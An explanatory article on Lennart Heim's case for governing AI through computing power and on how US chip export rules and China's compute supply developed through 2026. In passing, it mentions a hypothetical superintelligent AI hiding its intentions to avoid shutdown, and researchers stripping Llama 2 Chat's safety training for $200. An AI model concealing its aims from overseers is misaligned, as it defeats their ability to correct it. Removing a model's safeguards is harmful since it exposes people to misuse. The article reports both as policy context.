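# Lennart Heim's 2023 case for governing AI through computing power, and what followed

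## What did Heim argue in 2023?

Compute governance is the attempt to influence who builds artificial intelligence, and how, through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means processing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. Examples of compute governance include export bans on advanced chips, public supercomputers for academics, and laws that require companies to report very large AI projects.

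Lennart Heim, a computer engineer by training, worked on the idea as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The most detailed record of his early views is *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), by Wiblin and Harris, the transcript of an almost three-hour conversation with host Rob Wiblin that the 80,000 Hours Podcast released on 22 June 2023. Two months earlier, Heim had discussed monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023). He worked at RAND, an American policy research institute, from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*.

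The interview came out three months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and eight months after the United States introduced its first controls on AI chips, which barred sales of the best ones to China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently told a Senate hearing that a compute threshold might be a sensible trigger for regulation. Heim said compute governance was already happening, but "without a lot of knowledge".

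Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the case more fully in February 2024, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its nineteen authors, several of them OpenAI staff, do not all endorse every claim in it, so it is an imperfect guide to Heim's own views. In a short companion piece, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise the worry that the paper might favour AI developers and call that suspicion "healthy".

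### Compute, FLOP and AI chips

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Heim complained that newspapers confuse the two measures, which differ as distance differs from speed. Chips also work faster on shorter numbers (8 bits instead of 64, say), so a chip's speed means little unless the length of the numbers is also stated.

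In this debate, an AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for AI, such as Nvidia's A100 or its successor, the H100. These chips descend from the graphics processors in gaming computers. They perform the same operation many times in parallel and exchange data with one another very fast, which matters when thousands of them work on one job. Heim guessed that they make up less than 1% of all chips. Sastry and colleagues later estimated the 2022 share at about one in 400,000.

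In training, a model processes huge amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips for months, while running one copy of the finished model may need a few dozen chips at most. But models have so many users that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference. Amazon's cloud business said inference made up 90% of its own machine-learning workload. A regulator who watches for large clusters of chips will therefore see training runs and mass-market services but miss someone who runs a few copies of a stolen or published model.

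### Why chips and not algorithms

Heim's argument starts from the improvements in AI that came with more compute. Researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as developers add training compute. Developers responded by using more of it. The compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, and Sastry and colleagues count a 350-million-fold rise over thirteen years. Better chips account for only part of that growth, since the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years or so. The rest came from companies spending more on larger clusters. Heim thought fewer than ten data centres in the world could train a frontier model.

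He then compared compute with the other main inputs to AI, algorithms and data, which are files that anyone who obtains them can copy. Heim called compute excludable because a chip is a physical object. Its owner can refuse access to it, and nobody else can use it while one person is using its full capacity.

Chips are also easy to count. If a regulator knows how many chips an organisation has, and of what kind, it can work out the most computation that organisation could carry out. There is no such measure for algorithms. Data can be measured in gigabytes, but a gigabyte of Wikipedia is more useful to a developer than a gigabyte of Reddit, and there is no agreed scale for the difference. Wiblin suggested talent as a fourth ingredient, but Heim thought it was an input to the other three.

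Advanced chips also come from very few places. Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and Heim put its share of the market for cutting-edge chips at about 90%. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. A regulator who wants to change how the world makes AI chips has to persuade only a handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

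Heim called two of these points "fundamental features": people can be kept from using chips, and chips can be counted. He called the concentrated supply chain a "state of affairs", which could change, though he did not expect it to soon. A Chinese rival to ASML would remove much of Washington's control over who gets chips, but chips would be as countable as before. Sastry and colleagues add that export bans give the excluded country a stronger reason to build that rival.

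All this shows that governments could govern chips in 2023. Governing AI through chips also depends on advanced models continuing to need large amounts of computing power, and researchers at any laboratory might find a way to train them with far less. Heim said the approach would fail if a new algorithm, a "transformer 2.0" (the transformer is the design behind current language models), let anyone train GPT-4 on a smartphone.

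### What he wanted to do with it

Heim saw three uses for compute in governance: knowledge, distribution and enforcement. Governments can learn who has chips, where they are and what their owners do with them. They can influence who gets computing power, as when Britain and the United States give academics computing time or withhold chips from a reckless company. And a regulator can enforce rules by cutting off anyone who breaks them. Sastry and colleagues use the same three categories but call the first two visibility and allocation.

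Heim's concrete proposals were more tentative than those in a policy paper would be. He presented most of them as things one could imagine, and when Wiblin asked whether it was practical to stop people from amassing compute, he began his answer with "Open question".

Heim said he wanted a registry of everyone with more than about 5,000 AI chips, along with some knowledge of who was using them. He also described two kinds of licence. Developers would need the first, which he called an "AI driver's licence", before training a model above a certain size. Regulators would decide whether to grant it by judging the company, since there would be no model to test yet. The second licence would apply to the trained model. Evaluators would test it for dangerous abilities, and the developer could release it only if it passed.

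Cloud providers, which rent out computing by the hour, would carry out much of the oversight. Most AI laboratories either belong to a provider or rent from one, so a regulator could deal with a few providers rather than the laboratories. Providers already know how many chips a customer used and for how long, because they bill on that basis. They could check who their customers are and refuse to run an unlicensed model. They can also end a rental at any time, whereas an exported chip is hard to recover. Heim expected the arrangement to begin voluntarily and thought several leading laboratories would sign up.

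However, providers promise not to look at what customers run. Netflix relies on that promise when it rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor in video. A bill for chip-hours doesn't show whether the customer used them for one large training run, ten small ones, or a popular chatbot. But a customer who bought too few chip-hours to cross the threshold can't have crossed it on that provider's machines, and Heim thought that this alone "gets you a long way".

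For models already in use, he wanted police and other authorities to be able to contact cloud providers directly and have a system switched off within hours if, for example, someone were using it for a mass disinformation campaign. The precedent was shutting down the servers of illegal online drug markets, whose anonymous owners ignore lawyers' letters. This would help with cruder misuse and malfunction, but Wiblin remarked that it would do nothing against a superintelligent system that hid its intentions until it was too late to switch it off.

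Heim proposed sending chips only to allied countries that would enforce the same rules, so that developers couldn't escape them by training models abroad. This was much more ambitious than the 2022 controls, because it would use export controls to make access to chips depend on enforcing shared rules, rather than just to deny chips to one rival. He also mentioned an international "compute bank", modelled on proposals for a nuclear fuel bank, but said he was not recommending it.

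Sastry and colleagues expanded the registry proposal. In their version, chipmakers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip, and each chip would carry a unique identifier from manufacture onwards. Sastry and colleagues left open the problem of how to add this identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

### Five thousand chips for six months

To show how a threshold might work, Heim said that a model at the limit would take roughly 5,000 chips for six months, and that regulators could look out for anyone who wanted that many. He named neither the chip nor the limit, but the limit can be estimated by assuming the chips were A100s. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40% of that speed. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds.

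5,000 × 312 trillion × 0.4 × 15.8 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Elsewhere in the interview, Heim said that 10²⁵ FLOP sounded like a dangerous size to him. According to the transcript, that is roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which is close enough for a rule of thumb, so the example still works.

It also exposes a weakness in a registry that counts chips. An H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion operations per second. Even at 30% utilisation, some 2,100 of them would complete the same 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, well under the 5,000-chip threshold. A cluster of 2,500 A100s would do it in a year. A limit on the number of chips has to fall as chips improve, and it also needs a rule on how long someone uses them.

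Heim estimated that such rules would affect fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30. That estimate was for orders of more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months, which on the same assumptions is a fifteenth of the computation in his main example. The number of organisations above that higher threshold must have been smaller still. He told owners of gaming computers who feared for their graphics cards that he was not worried about ten cards, or hundreds, or perhaps even thousands.

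### Rules built into the chip

Wiblin asked about a more ambitious idea, now usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features inside a chip that report on its use or limit it. If Nvidia or TSMC added them, they would cover most of the world's AI compute. Heim agreed that they were possible in principle, since an iPhone runs only software that Apple has approved.

His warning came from Nvidia's experience. During the cryptocurrency boom, miners were buying up the graphics cards that gamers wanted, so Nvidia added a limit that detected the mining of one currency, Ethereum, and slowed the card down. The limit worked for a while, but Nvidia accidentally released software without it, hackers stole some of the company's source code in 2022, and users eventually got round the limit.

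Heim pointed out that Nvidia had an easy case because it knew exactly which calculation to look for. AI training takes many forms, changes every year, and could be disguised on purpose. The gamers and miners who tried to get around Nvidia's control wanted cheap computing, but a state that depended on restricted chips would spend heavily to unlock them, and if it succeeded the whole control would be worthless. Policymakers "just always love hardware", he said, and he had to keep telling them that it was not secure.

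He was more hopeful about mechanisms that let developers prove claims about their training. Two laboratories, or two countries, might agree to train no model above a certain size and then use cryptography to show that they had complied. He cited a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. It is harder to prove that the remaining chips were not used for training, and he called that an open research question. In the meantime, the cloud offered a partial solution to the security problem, because a customer who rents a chip over a network has no physical access to it.

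Sastry and colleagues are also cautious. They describe chips that could connect to only a limited number of others, chips that stop working when a digital licence expires, and training runs that cannot start without electronic signatures from several parties. They call this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" and note that a remote off-switch would be a valuable target for hackers.

### A blunt tool

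Heim repeatedly called compute a "blunt tool", because taking away someone's chips stops their harmless projects along with the dangerous ones. He also did not think compute governance was enough on its own. A regulator can use a compute threshold to identify which models deserve attention, but someone else still has to decide what a safe model is and how to test for it. He said he had changed his mind on this, and that he had earlier heard people describe compute governance as a complete solution.

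Heim supported the American export controls with reservations. He was more confident about the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which kept China dependent on foreign suppliers, than about those on the chips themselves, which he called "more debatable". He still favoured the chip controls on balance and wanted the 2022 rule tightened, though he would have preferred a treaty.

The interview covered surveillance only briefly, and Wiblin put the subject off to a later episode. Heim accepted that some of the mechanisms could help to build a surveillance state, and his main reassurance was that he meant only specialised AI chips in data centres. The 2024 paper discusses the problem at much greater length. It warns that records of who computes what could expose personal information and trade secrets, that a central authority over compute would attract both spies and lobbyists, and that authoritarian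 governments could use the same tools to entrench themselves. Heim and colleagues write in the companion piece that "some things are better ungoverned". The paper proposes exempting consumer hardware and small-scale use, reserving advance restrictions for harms too large to compensate afterwards, and reviewing every threshold at least once a year.

### How long would it work?

Wiblin's main objection was that restricting access to large clusters might work for only five or ten years, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability and computation keeps getting cheaper. Heim said that the computation required halved about every year, at least in image recognition, where researchers had measured it, and that the price of computation halved about every two years. These rates implied that small organisations would before long be able to train models at GPT-4's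 level, a forecast Heim made with several reservations. Wiblin concluded that governments would then have to police ordinary computers, gather all the powerful ones in a few guarded places, or let dangerous models spread.

Heim accepted much of this. He agreed that compute governance could not keep a given ability out of reach forever, and said that this was too high a bar for his research to meet. But he distinguished two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of ability, while the performance effect lets those with the most compute go further than before on the same budget. He argued that the leaders therefore stay ahead, and that governments can still regulate them because they are few and need enormous clusters. If the leaders are also reasonably well-intentioned, their better models can help defend everyone else against the weaker models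 that are widely available.

He added that the compute used at the frontier was growing faster than efficiency gains were lowering the barrier. He claimed only that this "buys us a couple of more years". He then loosely mentioned 10, 20 and 30 years, without committing to a date.

The reply defends compute governance by narrowing its aim to keeping the leaders accountable and ahead. Whether that is enough depends on whether responsible actors can use better models to undo the harm others do with weaker ones. Wiblin doubted this for computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to fix them all, and Heim conceded that some kinds of attack strongly favour the attacker. Sastry and colleagues put the same question in terms of relative and absolute capabilities. Control of the largest clusters continues to help if the danger depends on how far a model is behind the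 best one, but it becomes less useful every year if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen.

Some dangerous abilities may not require a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, beat human experts with less than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Other researchers used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had published for anyone to download. Sastry and colleagues cite both cases and accept that rules on compute cannot reliably govern either kind of model.

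## Did the US chip rules become what he asked for?

The US chip rules only partly became what Heim asked for. In October 2023 the United States fixed the flaw he had criticised in its first chip rule, though not in the way he suggested. A rule of January 2025 came close to his idea of supplying chips only to countries that enforce common standards, but the government abandoned it within four months. Since November 2026 the rules have also covered chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. None of these rules makes access to chips depend on training or testing AI models safely.

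### The first rule and its loophole

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. One part restricted the equipment China needed to make advanced chips, and the other restricted sales of finished AI chips. Heim thought both were needed, because a ban on sales achieves little if the buyer can make its own chips. He told Wiblin and Harris that Washington could press the Dutch to join in because ASML's machines use American software and lasers.

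The sales ban covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that the chip control applied only to China and that BIS would normally refuse a licence.

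Nvidia's A100 was just over the first limit (312 × 16 = 4,992) and exactly at the second. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and later the H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Heim estimated that the slower links made training 10% more costly, or "maybe 30%, if you're really lucky". He thought anyone who considered AI important would pay that. He wanted the cost to rise at least tenfold, and proposed that BIS cover more chips and perhaps lower the interconnect limit. The 2022 rule let chip designers raise calculation speed indefinitely as long as the links stayed slow.

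He also explained why BIS had tested the links. Officials were worried about supercomputers, but they had to write a rule about single chips, and a good gaming chip can calculate about as fast as a data-centre chip. A test of speed alone would catch gaming chips immediately and perhaps MacBooks within five years. The 2022 rule also restricted supercomputers directly. Heim recalled the definition as operations per square metre, but it uses volume. KPMG (2022) gives it as 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. His objection holds for either version, because an operator can space the machines further apart.

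### A limit on speed alone

BIS dropped the interconnect test a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, relies on total processing performance (TPP), which is still speed multiplied by bit length, and keeps the limit of 4,800. It adds performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a designer could split one fast chip into several small ones and sell them together.

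The TPP of Nvidia's main chips follows from their speed on 16-bit numbers:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP (speed × 16) | Interconnect, GB/s | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | about 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 990 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 990 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
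| H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, where a lower tier of control begins for chips of its density. Its links are as fast as the H100's, so BIS had moved in the opposite direction from Heim's suggestion on interconnect. But the new rule came much closer to the penalty he wanted. A Chinese developer needed almost seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic speed. The penalty was smaller for running finished models, because that depends heavily on how fast a chip reads its memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100.

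Heim's warning about gaming chips proved right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that BIS had created a licence exception for such cases, which let companies export some consumer chips after notifying it. Nvidia nevertheless replaced the card in China with a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, whose TPP is under 4,800.

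He had also predicted that the controls would become more effective with time. If the best chips double in speed every year and China can buy only the old ones, its developers will need twice as many chips after one year, and 16 times as many after four, to match developers who have the newest chips. That is in addition to the growth in everyone's clusters. The argument assumes the government leaves the limit where it is.

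### Chips for countries that follow the rules

In 2023 Heim imagined telling other countries that "you only get these chips if you follow these rules". BIS took a step in that direction in October 2024 with a programme to approve foreign data centres in advance, so exporters could supply them without applying for a licence each time. Operators might have to give BIS details of their customers and security. The host country's government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

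Three months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained shut out. Most other countries each received a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through the end of 2027. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

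Companies that passed a security review could build beyond the national quotas, but they had their own limits. For example, a company from an allied country could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, according to the provision's text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations.

The rule also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless anyone could download their weights. That threshold, which BIS could raise later, was ten times the size that Heim had said sounded dangerous to him.

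*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule as giving access to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". This is close to Heim's idea, but the conditions dealt mainly with theft and smuggling. A data centre had to guard its chips and any model weights stored on them, but its customers could train any model without testing it for dangerous abilities. The US government had also assigned most countries to their tiers before asking them to do anything.

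Companies and allied governments protested. The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, even though they share a single market with the other ten. Nvidia argued that quotas would drive buyers towards Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with countries it treated as second-tier. Heim's proposal would have met some of the same resistance, because it also made other countries' access to chips depend on American approval.

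### Selling to China again

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so interconnect bandwidth was again a criterion, 18 months after BIS had dropped it. In July the government reversed course and promised to grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

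A much larger concession followed in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. BIS now judges each application on its merits. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, with a TPP more than three times the 2023 limit, and has more memory. An exporter may send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it sells to American customers. It must also vet the buyer, list anyone who will use the chips remotely, and have an independent laboratory test the chips.

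Supporters of such sales, including Nvidia and the White House adviser David Sacks, argued that if American companies stayed away, Huawei would take over the Chinese market and use the profits to catch up. They thought it better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software. Opponents replied that the controls on equipment kept Huawei from making enough good chips to fill the gap, so the H200s would add to China's computing power rather than replace Chinese products. The supporters' concern resembles the warning by Sastry and colleagues that bans encourage a rival industry. But three years of controls had already given China a reason to build one, and access to one more type of American chip was unlikely to remove it.

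The H200 decision also undid much of the growing penalty that Heim had expected. Nvidia's B200, a newer chip that remained unavailable to China, performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second. Matching one B200 takes 15 H20s but only two or three H200s. The volume cap is a share of American sales, so it doesn't set a fixed limit on how much computing power China can buy.

Later in 2026 the government began to tighten the rules again. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten that provision, so when the government stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could argue that the licence requirement no longer applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that it still did, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026)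 explains. Subsidiaries could keep the chips they already had, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that data centres did not have to stop using them.

### Renting chips abroad

The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres they did not own. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. Heim had called the cloud "another choke point" in 2023, but for more than three years the chip rules barely restricted it.

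BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule restricts what may happen to the chips, and still does not treat renting as an export. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and those that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS decides case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

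"Large" means more than 12 million TPP, added up across all the chips that serve these customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers a single data centre or several that work together as one. In H100s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations that Heim associated with GPT-4. The limit is much stricter than his 5,000-chip registry, and it allows fewer chips as they get faster. But it doesn't restrict how long the chips can be used, so a customer just below it can keep computing for years. A Chinese company might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. One large training run would be awkward with this arrangement, but the company could easily run many copies of a finished model.

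The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter licensing.

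This resembles the oversight Heim wanted from cloud providers, because they must know who their large customers are and the government can make them turn some away. But his rules would have applied to anyone training a large model, whereas the 2026 rule depends on where the customer is headquartered. A reckless British or American company could therefore rent ten thousand chips in Malaysia without triggering the remote-access limit.

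One exemption does depend on what the customer is computing. Data centres may serve Chinese companies without a licence if the chips run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. To use this exemption, a data centre has to know what its customers are running, although data centres usually promise not to inspect customers' work.

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The new rule is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but BIS can still change it, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS did not write the rule, and its announcement, BIS (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised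 the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### Chips that report their location

Congress has considered going further. The House has passed a bill by the New York Republican Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, and exporters to tell BIS if chips turned up in the wrong place. It has not become law. In mid-November 2026, the Associated Press listed chip tracking among the proposals still before the Senate, along with one that would let Congress review licences for sales to China.

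A location check can work by timing a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem further away.

Such a check requires less of the hardware than the mechanisms Heim discussed in 2023, because the chip doesn't have to recognise AI training or switch itself off. His warning about security still applies, since someone who extracts the secret key can send the chip's replies from a different machine, and a state with the chip in its own laboratory has plenty of time to try. The check also locates only the chip, which a customer in another country may be using over a network.

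### What the rules are for

Heim hoped that the controls would dampen the race between the United States and China. Whenever someone proposed slowing AI down, he said, the reply was "But China". If China were clearly not about to take the lead, American companies and politicians would have less reason to hurry, and common safety rules would have to cover fewer developers. He also warned that believing in a race changes policy, whether or not the race is real.

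BIS gives different reasons. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. The 2023 rule again cites military modernisation. The AI Diffusion Rule had the broadest purpose, since BIS wanted to spread American AI to trusted countries as well as keep it from others. The November 2026 rule returns to threats from abroad and lists weapons development, cyber-attacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

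Some politicians support the controls because they want to win the AI race. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the 2026 rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Heim also wanted the leading developers to stay ahead, but so that they could be careful. A larger lead may give American developers time for safety work, but the chip rules do not require them to use it that way.

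## Has limiting chips limited who can build powerful AI?

In 2026 Chinese companies had roughly a sixth as much computing power as American ones, and their best models were about half a year behind. The chip controls have probably limited how many advanced models China can train and how many people can use them, but Chinese developers still build them. For small developers everywhere, the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen faster than Heim expected.

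### A gap that was supposed to compound

Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the export controls "get exponentially more effective over time". This is because chips are getting faster and the leaders' clusters are growing. If chip speed and cluster size both double every year, a developer who can buy only the original chips needs four times as many after one year to keep up, and 64 times as many after three, so a cluster of 5,000 chips would have to grow to 320,000 in three years.

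Heim did not expect this from the 2022 rule as written. When Wiblin asked whether China's largest training runs would fall steadily further behind, Heim said no, because the rule had a loophole for chips with slow links. A fair test of his prediction therefore starts in November 2023, when BIS began restricting chips by processing speed alone, regardless of how fast their links were.

Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, usually calculated by dividing a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which draws on company accounts and analysts' estimates, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%. China's share had been falling, as Heim predicted.

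However, Epoch AI's figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
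| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Smuggling and rental supply just over half of it, so without them the gap would roughly double. A third of the legal purchases were A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold during the one year the first rule's loophole was open.

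The figures for smuggling and rental are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be adding more than 60% to China's supply. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese provider. The deal was lawful at the time, but it is about 45 times the amount that now triggers a licence requirement.

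A second article in ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training runs need. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total depends on an assumption about how much of its chips' capacity China uses. The estimated need was only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which the author scaled up by assuming 20% use. At 30%, the total would have been 1.9 million.

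Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total on paper, but nobody has established how well its chips perform in practice. SMIC, which manufactures them, is expanding. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Capacity on that scale would be enough for tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. No Chinese company yet makes this memory in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

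### Why Chinese models are so close

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat one of Anthropic's recent flagship models in a popular ranking. Axios (2026) responded with an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead*.

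How far Kimi K3 trailed the leading models depends on the test. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found a gap of about a month and a half on an index dominated by coding and agent tasks, and about five months on Epoch AI's broader index. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months. The British and American testing institutes, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it significantly below the leading models at hacking. A single percentage, such as the 2.7% gap between the top models in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), doesn't show these differences.

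These lags also measure how long ago an American developer last had a model as good as China's best. Looking ahead, scaling01 expected China to need nine to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as much as nine months.

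It may seem odd that a country with a sixth of the computing power is only months behind. But a large difference in chips translates into a short delay when the whole field is moving fast. Heim put the growth in training compute at one doubling every six months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Together, these rates double the leaders' effective compute 3.5 times a year. A sixfold shortage is 2.6 doublings:

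2.6 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.74 years, or about nine months

The calculation assumes that both countries know the same methods and use the same share of their chips for training. It is rough, but it gives a delay close to the observed one. By the same calculation, doubling the compute gap to twelvefold would put Chinese models only another three or four months behind. Comparing the best models is therefore a poor way to tell whether the controls are working.

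In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one on several tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and commentators declared the export controls a failure. Heim replied in a RAND commentary, *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), that DeepSeek had trained on H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to get round the 2022 rule. He argued that effective limits were little more than a year old, that Chinese data centres were still running on chips bought before those limits took effect, and that the shortage would appear when those centres needed to expand.

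In May 2025 he took the argument further in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, also for RAND. He expected Chinese developers to keep producing models close to the best American ones. He wrote that America's real advantage was its total computing power, which determines how many models a country can train and how widely it can run them. A company with more chips can try more experiments, serve more customers and run more AI agents at once.

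There is some evidence that limiting chips has limited who can build powerful AI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 60% of ChinaTalk's total for all of China. A writer who visited several leading Chinese labs concluded in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* that compute shortages were holding them back. The research group IAPS calculates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that with 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could in theory serve 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports.

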